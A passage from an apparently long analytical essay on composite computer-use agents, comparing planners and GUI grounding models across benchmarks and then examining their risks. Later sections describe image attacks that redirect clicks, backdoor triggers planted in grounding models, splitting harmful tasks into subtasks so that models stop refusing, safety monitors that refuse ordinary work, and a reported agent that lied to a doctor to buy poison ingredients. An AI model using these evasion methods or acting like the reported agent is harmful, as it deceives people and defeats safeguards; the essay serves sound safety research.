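| Original | 55.1% | 65.2% | 10.1 |
| Reworded so that no software knowledge is needed | 67.7% | 72.2% | 4.5 |

One reworded item replaces "Open the filter function for search settings" with an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. The smaller model with clear instructions outperforms the larger one with the original instructions. Clear wording also cuts the larger model's advantage by more than half.

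The planner in a composite agent writes the descriptions of the targets, so the planner and the grounding model interact within a single click, whether or not the plan is good. A planner that describes targets well raises the accuracy of both grounding models and makes the choice between them less important. The grounding accuracy that a developer measures therefore depends partly on how well the test's instructions describe the targets.

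### The same pairs on Windows

Savarese and colleagues repeated the four pairings on WindowsAgentArena, with a quite different pattern:

| Grounding model | With o3 | With GPT-5 | Gain from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 47.9% | 49.2% | 1.3 |
| GTA1-32B | 51.2% | 50.6% | −0.6 |
| Gain from GTA1-32B | 3.3 | 1.4 | |

The larger grounding model again adds 2.35 points on average. Replacing o3 with GPT-5, which added about eight points on OSWorld-Verified, adds only 0.35 here on average and slightly lowers the score of the agent with GTA1-32B. The larger grounding model helped GPT-5 less than it helped o3, an interaction of −1.9 points.

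With 154 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points and the interaction has one of about 8, so none of these differences is reliable. The lack of a clear planner effect is still informative. How much each part supplies depends on the pair of models and the set of tasks, so an assessor can't apply the proportions from one benchmark to another.

### When pairing stops adding much

Savarese and colleagues' results also allow a comparison between GTA1 and a native agent built on the same planner. On the original OSWorld, GTA1-7B with o3 completed 45.2% of tasks within 100 steps, while OpenAI's computer-use agent based on o3 completed 42.9% within 200 steps.

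A good part of this lead comes from GTA1's method of choosing among eight proposals at each step. With one proposal per step, the same two models scored 43.4%, about level with the native agent. The extra proposals therefore added nearly two points with no change to either model, about as much as upgrading from GTA1-7B to GTA1-32B added on OSWorld-Verified.

The contrast with Jedi fits the opposing view that a grounding model's value depends on what the planner lacks. GPT-4o, which clicks very badly, gained about 18 points or more from a separate grounding model. But a separate grounding model gave almost no gain relative to a version of o3 that OpenAI had made for operating computers.

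### Changing only the grounding model

Two other benchmarks keep the planner fixed and try a wider range of grounding models. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 416 desktop tasks by how much the agent has to work out. At the lowest level, the user spells out each operation. At the next, the user gives only a goal, but conditions are predictable. The third level adds disturbances such as unexpected pop-ups, and the fourth requires long workflows across several applications.

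They used GPT-4o as the planner throughout. The table shows their results next to the ScreenSpot-Pro scores that Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) list in *GUI-Actor*, the paper that introduces one of the four grounding models.

| Grounding model | ScreenSpot-Pro | Steps spelled out (25 tasks) | Goal only (234) | Disturbances (115) | Long workflows (42) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o clicks) | 0.8% | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
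| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Aguvis-7B | 22.9% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0% | 3.4% |
| UGround-7B | 31.1% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 0% | 4.0% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 40.7% | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0% | 11.5% |

The grounding model with the highest click-test score, by a wide margin, also completed the most tasks. The other three rank differently on the two measures. UGround's grounding accuracy is over 12 points higher than OS-Atlas's, but it did slightly worse on tasks. Each of the three completed between 14 and 19 tasks, so their order on the task benchmark may be due to chance.

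The middle columns are more informative. When the instructions spell out each step, GPT-4o has little to plan, and replacing Aguvis with GUI-Actor raises the success rate from 4% to 40%. When the user states only a goal, the same change adds about ten percentage points. On the two hardest levels it adds nothing, because the agents fail whichever grounding model they use. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe agents at these levels filling in a form before reading the email that contains the information for it, and clicking aimlessly because they haven't broken the task down.

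These results vary the tasks, not the planner, so they don't refute additivity as defined above. But the value of good clicking depends heavily on whether GPT-4o can plan the task, so it would be odd if that value were the same for a planner that can handle far more tasks.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap on 49 Windows tasks from OSWorld, again with GPT-4o as the planner. GUI-Actor-7B completed six tasks (12.2%), and their retrained version of Aguvis-7B completed two (4.0%).

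The other benchmark, *JARVISGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is more recent and uses a stronger planner. It tested agents on tasks that move between an Android phone, a Windows computer and an Ubuntu computer. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a general vision-language model, took all three screens as input and planned the actions, and each of six different models in turn found the coordinates.

On 118 single tasks, success ranged from 28.8% with MAI-UI-8B to 42.4% with H Company's Holo2-30B-A3B. On 150 workflows averaging about three subtasks each, it ranged from 1.3% to 8.0%. Where one device had to use the output of another, no agent got above 2%. Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute many of these failures to agents losing track of the work. For example, an agent couldn't work out where a file was on another device, or treated a transfer as complete when it had never happened.

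Results on single tasks only partly predicted results on workflows. Holo2 came first on both, but UI-Venus-Ground-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which tied at 37.3% on single tasks, completed two and nine workflows respectively. Even testing a grounding model inside a working agent with the right planner isn't enough to establish how well it will do on longer tasks.

### Changing only the planner

In Agent S2, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the planner while keeping the grounding experts fixed raised the success rate at 50 steps from 26.6% to 34.5%. This gain of 7.9 points is close to what GPT-5 added to GTA1 on OSWorld-Verified.

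The change is much larger for Jedi-7B. It scored 27.0% with GPT-4o as its planner, and Savarese and colleagues list it at 51.0% with o3, both with a limit of 100 steps. The grounding model, and so its grounding accuracy, was the same in both cases. Part of the difference may come from the benchmark, since the first score is from the original OSWorld and the second is from the corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified. Among the agents that Savarese and colleagues list with scores on both editions, the largest rise is 7.9 points. If the corrections raised Jedi's score by no more than that, at least 16 of the 24 points came from the planner.

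A new planner can also use the grounding tools differently. On office tasks in Agent S2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 29.1% and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.6%. Agashe and colleagues found that the older model used the text reader and the spreadsheet interface almost twice as often.

### How click errors build up over a task

A simple model that extends the earlier six-click example to imperfect plans and second tries helps to explain why the gains vary so much. Let $p$ be the chance that the planner produces a sound plan, $q$ the chance that a click hits its target, and $n$ the number of clicks the task requires. If every click has to succeed, then

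$$\text{success} = p \times q^n$$

With a sound plan, 90% accuracy per click and ten clicks, the agent succeeds only 35% of the time, because $0.90^{10} = 0.35$.

A good planner can make up for a weak grounding model. Now suppose that the planner checks the next screenshot after each click and retries once if the click missed. A click fails for good only if both attempts miss, which happens with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The accuracy per click is then effectively 99%, so the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the same grounding model, because $0.99^{10} = 0.90$. The retries add only one click per task on average.

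But if the planner catches only half of the misses, effective accuracy is 94.5% and success falls to 57%.

The same improvement in grounding can therefore be worth very different amounts. In the following examples, a new grounding model raises accuracy per click from 90% to 95% on a ten-click task:

| Planner | Success at 90% | Success at 95% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan 40% of the time, never retries | 14% | 24% | 10 points |
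| Sound plan 80% of the time, never retries | 28% | 48% | 20 points |
| Sound plan 80% of the time, retries every miss once | 72% | 78% | 6 points |

Better planning doubles the value of the new grounding model, because more of its clicks serve a plan that can work. Better recovery from mistakes reduces that value. Stronger planners probably improve at both, so the two effects act in opposite directions. They might happen to cancel out for o3 and GPT-5, which would make GTA1's results look additive, but the next planner might not fit that pattern.

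The model makes the strong assumptions that every click is equally hard and that missing one doesn't change the chance of missing the next. It also assumes that the task has only one route, with no keyboard shortcut around a difficult button. The version with retries further assumes that a miss does no damage, that the second attempt is independent of the first, and that the agent has enough steps left to retry.

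Real agents depart from nearly all of these. A grounding model that misreads an icon will often misread it again unless the planner describes it differently. But agents also find other routes. Agashe and colleagues examined 29 tasks that Agent S2 failed within 15 steps but completed within 50. Most often, the extra steps let it try another way to reach an element or page, or another way to interact with it.

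Taken literally, the model overstates how much click accuracy matters. GTA1's accuracy on the reworded OSWorld-G items rises from 67.7% to 72.2% with the larger version. If those rates applied to each of six clicks per task, the success rate would rise by nearly half. The actual increase on OSWorld-Verified was about 4% in relative terms. Retries, keyboard shortcuts and the many easy clicks that OSWorld-G underrepresents could all contribute to the difference.

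Independence is also a poor assumption across tasks. With Holo2, the agent in *JARVISGUI* completed on average 19% of the subtasks in a workflow. If subtasks succeeded independently at that rate, even workflows with only two subtasks would succeed less than 4% of the time, yet the agent completed 8% of all workflows. Its successes were concentrated in the easier workflows. The formula helps show how planning and clicking affect each other, but it is not a reliable way to forecast an agent's success from a grounding score.

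### What a grounding score can predict

A grounding score can predict which of two models will make the better agent when the gap between them is large and the planner can do the rest of the task. GUI-Actor's clear lead on ScreenSpot-Pro carried over to OS-MAP, and the specialised models beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Agent S2's visual expert. The score is also a reasonable warning sign, because if a new model reliably hits targets that every earlier one missed, planners that can already work out the steps may be able to complete tasks that depend on those targets.

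It can't predict the size of the gain, which also depends on how well the planner clicks on its own, how it describes targets, whether it notices missed clicks and which tasks it attempts. A slightly higher score doesn't reliably mean more completed tasks either, as the two versions of Jedi show. The second premise therefore holds only for clicks on a fixed set of instructions, not for an agent's success.

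A developer could close some of the gap by running the new model with several planners, as Savarese and colleagues did with two. By the same sampling formula as before, measuring an interaction to within two points either way would take nearly 10,000 tasks for each pair of models, about 27 times the size of OSWorld. Large effects can be found with far fewer tasks. A trial of a hundred would have revealed Jedi's effect on GPT-4o, provided that someone had thought to try that planner.

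## Risks that can be measured on the grounding model alone

Grounding scores are a poor guide to how many tasks an agent will finish. The case for separate assessment is stronger for errors made in converting a screenshot and a description into a point on the screen, because the grounding model usually does this alone. It may click when the target isn't there, click a dangerous button beside the right one, click the wrong place because the image was doctored, or contain a backdoor planted during training.

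These errors mainly threaten the person running the agent. Better grounding can reduce that risk while increasing the risk that someone uses an agent to do harm, since an agent that reliably clicks the right targets is more useful to a fraudster.

### Clicking when the target is absent

A planner sometimes specifies a target that isn't on the screen, perhaps because its plan is based on the wrong version of the program or because a menu hasn't opened yet. The safe response is for the grounding model to report that the target is missing. If it returns a point anyway, the agent clicks on something the planner didn't specify.

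OSWorld-G's 54 infeasible items test whether a model refuses instructions that can't be carried out, not whether it refuses to help with harm. The instructions are all harmless, so a model could get a perfect score on these items and still locate every button needed to commit a fraud.

| Model | Correct refusals on the 54 items | Accuracy on all 564 items |
|---|---|---|
| UGround-V1-7B | 0% | 36.4% |
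| Aguvis-7B | 0% | 38.7% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 0% | 47.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 0% | 57.1% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 7.4% | 27.7% |
| Jedi-7B | 7.4% | 54.1% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 18.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 45.2% |

Most of the specialised models never refused. Xie and colleagues write that only Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but their results also include refusals by Seed1.5-VL, a general model from ByteDance, and a few by OS-Atlas and Jedi. High overall accuracy doesn't show that a model can refuse, because a model that always clicks can still score 90% by getting right the 510 items that don't call for refusal. UI-TARS-72B never refuses but has higher overall accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a developer choosing between them on that measure would pick UI-TARS-72B.

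Jedi's 7.4% is only four items, even though its training data included 2.6 million mismatched examples, which Xie and colleagues made by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. These mismatches may be too easy. Learning to notice that a spreadsheet has no "Add to cart" button does little to teach a model to notice that an icon is Thunderbird, not Firefox. GTA1's training includes no mismatches, because every example has a target.

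*VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests harder mismatches. Zhou and colleagues made its 900 refusal items by taking valid instructions and changing the type, text, position or appearance of the target until nothing on the screen matched. The prompt tells the model to answer [-1, -1] if the task is infeasible, so a model can't fail just because it has no way to decline. Most models specialised in interfaces still did poorly, which Zhou and colleagues put down to overfitting.

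*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) uses similar conflicts, such as an instruction to click the blue button when the button is red, or a request for an item under 500 dollars when the only one costs 842.03. In a composite agent, the planner should catch the price conflict before calling the grounding model. It is harder to say which component should catch the colour conflict, because the planner may have misread the colour.

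A model that refused every instruction would score 100% on infeasible items, so the refusal rate is not enough by itself. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds an optional feasibility check before grounding and measures both how many impossible instructions it catches and how many valid ones it wrongly rejects. Both measurements need only screenshots and instructions. The grounding agent in *LookAgain* (2026) can also report failure with written feedback, which a planner could use to describe the target better or look elsewhere.

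The planner determines how often the grounding model receives a request for a missing element. If one planner requests a missing element in 1% of its steps and another in 10%, a grounding model that never refuses will make 10 stray clicks per thousand steps with the first and 100 with the second, even though its refusal rate is the same with both.

### Misses next to a destructive button

Many misses only stop the task and leave the user with nothing to undo. In an example from *ProBench* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet couldn't hit the search box on Airbnb's home page, so it failed every Airbnb task.

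A missed click in an email program can delete a message. For example, a toolbar could have Archive next to Delete, and two grounding models could each receive 1,000 requests to click Archive. If both hit it 950 times, each has 50 misses, but Model A might click Delete in 5 of them and Model B in 40. The other misses land on empty parts of the toolbar.

Both models have 95% grounding accuracy, and GTA1's reward would also treat their misses alike. To tell the models apart, a tester has to draw a second box around Delete and count the clicks inside it. This measurement needs no planner, but the standard tests omit it because they mark only the target.

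The count should cover more than one version of the screen. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) took 390 steps from web tasks and varied the page and the instruction separately. They tested one click at a time so that they could attribute every failure to grounding. Zooming the browser out to 70% lowered the three models' accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Identifying the target by its position relative to something else, instead of by name, lowered it by 27 to 56 points. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scores 89.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, got only 35.0% of these relational instructions right, while GTA1-7B got 65.8%.

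Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual clicks. When Wang and colleagues restyled the pages and shuffled the buttons, GTA1-7B's accuracy on relational instructions changed by only 0.3 points. But the outcome changed on 21.5% of the items, with hits becoming misses about as often as misses became hits. A website redesign could therefore make the click on Archive unreliable without noticeably changing the model's average score.

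The risk shown by the relational results also depends on how the planner describes its targets. If it writes "the button to the left of Delete" instead of "the Archive button", the grounding model gets a harder description that also mentions the dangerous button. A tester can measure the grounding model on both kinds of description, but only the planner's developer knows which kind the planner tends to write.

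Dragging creates a similar hazard in documents. If an agent selects one sentence too many and then types, it replaces text that the user wanted to keep. *Beyond Clicking* (Liao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 5,333 text selections in Word, PowerPoint and PDF readers. The test records whether the model drags at all, the average error at the two ends of the selection, in words, and whether the selection is exact. Existing models, including OpenAI's computer-use agent, often clicked when they should have dragged. In Agent S2, the planner chooses the type of action, so this bias would matter less than inaccurate endpoints. Modest training can improve the endpoints. After further training on 161,000 dragging examples, Jedi's rate of exact selections was up to 18 points higher than that of the strongest earlier models, and it remained as accurate on clicks as before.

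### Screens altered to misdirect clicks

An attacker can cause a model to misread an image by making small changes that people hardly notice. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested such attacks on SeeClick, OS-Atlas-7B and UGround-V1-7B, using ScreenSpot-v2 and no planner.

Among accidental flaws, blur, noise and changes in colour or contrast lowered accuracy by only about 5% at most, but low resolution lowered it from 82.3% to 44.9% for OS-Atlas and from 86.8% to 70.2% for UGround. Deliberate changes at full resolution removed on average 59% of OS-Atlas's correct answers and 41% of UGround's. Attempts to steer the click to a chosen spot succeeded only 0.4% of the time with OS-Atlas and 9.9% with UGround.

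Sixteen months later, *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) reported much stronger attacks on the same two models. Its method takes account of where the resulting click will land, whereas earlier methods mostly tried to disturb the model's reading of the image or its output text. The table gives success rates on items that each model got right before the attack.

| Attack | OS-Atlas-7B | UGround-V1-7B |
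|---|---|---|
| Cause any miss, best earlier method | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Cause any miss, MissClick | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| Redirect to a chosen element, earlier method | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| Redirect to a chosen element, MissClick | 44.9% | 62.7% |

In one example, an altered screenshot causes the model to click a shop's checkout button instead of its quantity field. Counting these redirected clicks is the same kind of measurement as counting clicks on Delete, except that the attacker chooses which element is wrongly clicked.

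These results partly support separate assessment, because the vulnerability belongs largely to particular weights. When Ran and Zhao tried images made for one model on the other, only 3% to 9% of the redirections worked. The attack needs full access to the model, but publishing the weights gives everyone that access. The results also become outdated, because a robustness test before release covers only the attacks known at the time. UGround's weights were the same in both studies, yet redirecting its clicks was difficult in the earlier study and worked more often than not in the later one.

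Laboratory figures probably overstate the danger to a composite agent. Ran and Zhao calculated each alteration for one screenshot and one instruction, and could change any part of the image. A malicious advertiser controls only part of the screen and would have to guess how the planner will describe its target. Simple treatments such as compressing or blurring the screenshot cut the rate of successful redirections to between 2% and 5%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 5 points. The attack in that test wasn't designed to withstand such treatment, and one that was might succeed more often. Neither study attached a planner, so it isn't known how often one would notice the checkout page and go back.

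### Tampered weights

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that stays dormant until a signal called the trigger appears. *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added doctored examples to the grounding data for two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The models learned to click wherever a small patch of visual noise appeared on the screen, regardless of the instruction.

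An ordinary grounding test wouldn't reveal the tampering. Without the trigger, the tampered 7B model was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a normal one. When the trigger was on the screen, the tampered model clicked on it 94.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the normal model.

Ye and colleagues also built composite agents, with GPT-4o as the planner and the tampered models doing the grounding. On web tasks, the trigger sent 82% of clicks to the attacker's chosen spot with the smaller model and 88% with the larger. On desktop tasks it sent 39% and 42% there, perhaps because those screenshots had a much higher resolution than the training images. The untampered models clicked the same spots 5% to 9% of the time. A tampered model could misdirect the click even if GPT-4o's plan was entirely correct.

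This hazard lies wholly in the grounding model, so a tester who knows the trigger can measure it without a planner. But testers usually won't know the trigger, and the model's other test scores don't reveal it, so the hazard is very hard to measure.

Knowing where the weights came from is more useful than testing them. Anyone can download an open model, retrain it and publish the result under a similar name. Comparing a file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with the original developer's would expose an altered copy. It wouldn't help if the developer had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, one scenario that Ye and colleagues consider. Further training on clean data doesn't reliably stop the trigger from working either. It cut the trigger's success rate from 80% to 40% when Ye and colleagues had tampered only with the language part of the model, but had little effect when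 they had tampered with the part that processes images, even with half as much clean data as the original training set.

They suggest two other defences: filtering triggers out of screenshots, and auditing the agent's actions for clicks in unexpected places. The planner or the surrounding program would have to run the audit, which could easily miss such clicks. In one example, a native agent is asked to search for a MacBook on eBay, and the tampered version clicks "Accept All" on a cookie notice that the normal version ignores. A planner that checked only whether the search was still on course would be unlikely to flag the click, since the notice has gone and the search can continue.

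### From error rate to damage

The error rate is the share of clicks that are wrong. Damage is whatever is still wrong when the agent finishes, and a planner can reduce it by noticing and reversing errors. Retrying a missed click may let the agent complete the task, but it doesn't restore a message that the first click deleted.

The table continues the Archive and Delete example and shows the number of messages lost per 1,000 requests to click Archive. It assumes that a careful planner looks at the screen after every click and restores 90% of wrongly deleted messages, while a hasty planner sends several actions before looking again and restores 30%.

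| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Careful planner, deletion can be undone | 0.5 | 4 |
| Hasty planner, deletion can be undone | 3.5 | 28 |
| Either planner, deletion is permanent | 5 | 40 |

Model B does eight times as much damage as Model A in every row. A test without a planner therefore ranks the models correctly and gives the right ratio of damage, provided the planner is equally good at catching both models' errors. But the test doesn't measure how much damage either model would do with a planner. Model A with a hasty planner loses nearly as many messages as Model B with a careful one, so an error rate can't be judged safe or unsafe without knowing the planner.

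The assumption that the planner catches all errors equally well can also fail. A click that opens the wrong program is obvious in the next screenshot. But archiving and deleting both remove a message from the inbox, and a small notice may be the planner's only sign of which one happened. A model whose errors look like successes can therefore do more damage than one whose errors are more frequent but easier to notice.

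Looking at the next screenshot doesn't help with a permanent deletion, because the check comes after the click. *GTA1* warns that actions in an interface often have irreversible effects. The planner can still help before the click, for instance by checking the proposed point against the screen. It can also avoid the toolbar by using keyboard shortcuts, as GTA1's prompt would encourage. If it archives nine messages out of ten this way, Model B makes 4 wrong deletions per 1,000 messages instead of 40, before any checking and with no change to the grounding model.

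## Which part of the agent can refuse a harmful task

The third premise of the argument for separate assessment is that the planner handles refusal and monitoring, because the grounding model has too little information to judge what a click is for. Refusal here means declining to help with a harmful task, not reporting that a target is missing, as it did in OSWorld-G.

### Two newsletters and one Send button

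Suppose the treasurer of a gardening club tells the planner in a composite agent to email a newsletter to 200 members. The newsletter ends with a reminder to pay the annual fee into the club's account. The planner opens the draft, checks it and asks the grounding model for "the Send button".

Now suppose the treasurer is a thief. The draft is identical, including the account number, but this time the account belongs to the treasurer. The planner is told to send the newsletter so that the fees go to the treasurer instead of the club. It again opens the draft and asks for "the Send button".

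The grounding model receives the same screenshot and the same phrase in both cases, so it is equally likely to refuse in each. The evidence of fraud is in the instruction, which only the planner receives. If a more careful thief left the purpose out of the instruction too, no part of the agent could detect the fraud.

In actual agents, the planner can tell the grounding model very little about the task. *LocalLSTC* (Li, Paik and Sui, 2026) describes an agent whose planner writes code for its clicks and adds a short comment to each one. The program sends GTA1-7B that comment as the description of the target. If a lone click has no comment, the program instead sends the planner's written reasoning for the step, which could reveal more of the task.

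### What refusal training could achieve

For requests that are identical, training can only change how often the grounding model refuses all of them. Let $h$ be the share of such requests that serve a fraud and $\rho$ the share that the model refuses. The number of honest requests it blocks for each fraudulent one is

$$\frac{\rho\,(1-h)}{\rho\,h} = \frac{1-h}{h}$$

If one request in 1,000 serves a fraud and the grounding model can't tell which, it blocks on average 999 honest emails for every fraudulent one, whether it refuses often or rarely. A fraudster can also bypass the grounding model by sending the email with a keyboard shortcut.

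Other harmful tasks do leave evidence on the screen, such as a threat typed into a message box. A developer could train a grounding model not to locate the Send button on such screens, but this could also stop a victim from forwarding the threat to the police, because the same text would be on the screen.

Anyone running the agent could also get around this training. They control the program that prepares the screenshots, so they could crop out the message and pass on only the toolbar. Cropping is already a common way to improve accuracy on small targets. They could also retrain the model, and the small dataset used to train GUI-Spotlight suggests that removing the refusals might not take many examples.

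*SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks whose harm becomes apparent only when information from several screens is combined. A grounding model that receives one screen at a time can't make that connection. Even a model with all the relevant information may not act on it. In a separate check, *SEAM* asked models whether to stop or proceed. Across five combinations of model and reasoning setting, the agents went on to confirm the harmful action in 16% to 68% of the cases where the check had produced the answer "stop". For one model, a high reasoning setting lowered this share from 62% to 16%.

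Even safeguards with far more information than a grounding model can refuse too much. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested MirrorGuard, a system that monitors an agent's screen and reasoning and intervenes when it detects a risk. With MirrorGuard, EvoCUA-8B, an open native agent, caused harm in 24% of 50 difficult tasks, down from 100%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks. A grounding model would have to make the same judgement from one screenshot and a phrase, so it would probably do worse.

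### Composite agents on harmful tasks

Several benchmarks from 2025 test whether computer-use agents cause harm. OS-Harm has 150 tasks, divided among harmful user requests, malicious instructions planted in the environment and mistakes by the agent. RiOSWorld has 492 tasks with risks from either the user or the environment. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) introduces CUAHarm, which runs 104 tasks in an isolated environment and checks the outcomes with programmed rules.

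Early scores on these benchmarks are now mostly outdated, but Ding and colleagues reran OS-Harm with somewhat newer models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, both from 2025, caused harm in about 9% of the tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did so in 40.7%, even when prompted to identify and refuse harmful actions.

Ding and colleagues' own benchmark, OS-Blind, includes composite agents. Its 300 desktop tasks all have innocent instructions. The harm comes from the surroundings, such as a phishing page, or from the result, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords. An agent fails a task if it causes harm in at least one of three runs. GPT-5 with Jedi-7B failed 98% of the tasks. The paper doesn't list a result for GPT-5 alone, so it is unclear whether adding Jedi made any difference. Since the instructions were innocent, the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 would refuse a user who openly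 asked for help with fraud.

A better test of where refusals come from is CoAct-1, an agent in which a planner hands subtasks to a second model, the operator. The operator can take up to five steps on each subtask, so it has more information and more freedom than a grounding model. Ding and colleagues tried two operators and three planners. For the two planners that they paired with both operators, pooling the results over all 300 tasks gives these failure rates:

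| Operator | GPT-5 as planner | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as planner |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 92.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 90.7% |

Working alone, UI-TARS never refused a task and failed 95% of them, while Claude failed 73.0%. With GPT-5 as the planner, the choice of operator between the two made almost no difference. The lowest failure rate came from pairing Claude, as a safety-trained planner, with UI-TARS, an operator that never refuses. Using Claude for both roles was worse, perhaps because Claude completes more of the subtasks it receives. Almost all of CoAct-1's refusals came from the planner, before it had handed over any work.

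Ding and colleagues investigated why Claude stopped refusing as an operator, using 43 tasks that it had consistently refused alone but not inside CoAct-1. Claude caused harm in 27.9% of the tasks when they gave it the original instructions again, and in 79.1% when they gave it the planner's full list of subtasks instead. When they asked Claude to infer the user's intention from the subtasks and used its answer as the instruction, the figure rose to 86.1%. They had chosen tasks that showed the effect, so it would be smaller on a random sample. Still, dividing the task evidently removed information that Claude needed to recognise the danger and couldn't reconstruct.

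In another test, Ding and colleagues varied the size of the subtasks on 80 tasks. The planner refused 5 tasks when the operator could take only two steps per subtask, and 15 when the planner had to hand over the whole task at once. The operator refused one or two in every condition. The researchers think the larger subtasks forced the planner to write out the whole plan, which exposed the risk. Refusal depends mainly on the planner, but the way an agent divides its work affects how often the planner refuses.

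A grounding model receives even smaller pieces of the task than CoAct-1's operator does. If Claude rarely refused when given instructions for five steps, there is little reason to expect a grounding model to refuse when given a description of one button.

### When a company hosts the planner

The third premise is strongest when a company runs the planner on its own servers. Even if the grounding model runs on the user's machine, the task and the screenshots go to the company. The company can train the planner to refuse harmful tasks, keep records of what users ask for, and close accounts.

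How well this works depends on the company. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks based on real violations of Chinese regulations, including fraud, harassment and fake reviews. They gave the agents 1,381 instructions to see whether they would refuse at the first step, and ran 50 tasks from start to finish on a real phone. A person reviewed every action before it ran and blocked the final harmful ones, such as posting an abusive comment, but these still counted as completed. Each agent used a single model, so the results apply to possible planners rather than to composite agents.

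| Model | Refused at first step | Refused on the phone | Completed on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium (hosted) | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro (hosted) | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (hosted) | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open) | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open) | 0% | 0% | 78% |

A hosted model can refuse most harmful tasks, as GPT-5.4-medium did. But Gemini, which is also hosted, completed more of them than GUI-Owl did, so hosting alone does little to guarantee refusal. Stronger models can also fail seriously. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to issue a prescription and paid for a substance that can be used to make a poison.

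The newsletter thought experiment resembles the tasks that hosted models missed most often. At the first step, Gemini refused 7.2% of harassment tasks but only 1.4% of fraud tasks, while Seed refused 11.5% of harassment tasks and 2.8% of fraud tasks. An insult is obvious from the instruction, but many of the fraud tasks consist of sending an ordinary-looking message or posting contact details. GPT-5.4-medium refused 41.7% of the fraud tasks, so a planner can recognise fraud, although it is difficult.

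GPT-5.4-medium refused far more often in the phone test than in the first-step test. The two tests used different numbers of tasks, but Sun and colleagues also point out that an agent may start a task and refuse partway through. In OS-Blind, by contrast, when Claude refused, it almost always did so at the first step. A planner that keeps the task and its history has a chance to reconsider, unlike a grounding model that receives each click separately.

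Monitoring can also catch harm that a planner might miss when it judges each request separately. Sun and colleagues include tasks such as mass reporting a competitor, where each report looks legitimate and the harm comes from the number of them. A company that sees an account file hundreds of reports can investigate. Someone could avoid this by spreading the reports over several accounts, but that takes more effort and gives the company other patterns to look for.

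Hosting also doesn't ensure that a planner stays safe when people combine it with other models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each one is safe on its own.

### When the planner runs on the user's machine

If the planner has open weights, people can run both it and the grounding model themselves. No company receives their requests, and there is no account to close. The planner may still refuse because of its training, but the user controls its weights, its instructions and what happens to its output. Even an unmodified planner may rarely refuse. Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version of a large open model, refused 2.2% of Sun and colleagues' tasks at the first step.

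Without a provider, the remaining protection might be that local planners are too weak to do much harm. Lee and Choi (2026) offer some support for this in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*. They used GTA1-7B for grounding and either Qwen3-VL-8B or Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as both planner and judge, on 361 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 15 steps. They ran the models on an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory, and varied how many earlier screenshots the planner received and how many plans it proposed at each step.

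Both pairs completed fewer tasks than the same planners did alone. Single models in the study weren't strong either, reaching about 28.6% when given four earlier screenshots. Proposing four plans instead of one recovered some of the loss, but it used many more tokens, and the pairs still completed fewer tasks than the single models.

Some of these failures came from the way the models were connected. The planner left out a required section or wrote an action as ordinary text instead of code, so the program couldn't pass the action on to GTA1. Better software can correct this, so it is a weak safeguard. The Qwen3-VL models could already find targets on a screen, so they also had less to gain from GTA1 than a planner that clicks badly.

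Li, Paik and Sui show how much better a local agent can be. Their program repairs badly formatted output and asks the planner to try again if necessary. It also keeps a record of the current subgoal, the evidence of progress and any errors, so that the planner doesn't have to work these out from the whole history at every step. The default grounding model is again GTA1-7B. These are the success rates on OSWorld-Verified within 50 steps:

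| Local planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.3% |

With 100 steps, the agent scored 47.6% using Qwen3.5-9B and 73.7% using Qwen3.8-27B. The second score is higher than the 63.4% that GPT-5 and GTA1-32B reached in GTA1's experiments. Everything ran on a workstation with one 96 GB graphics card, which is expensive for a home user but which a small company or a criminal group could easily afford.

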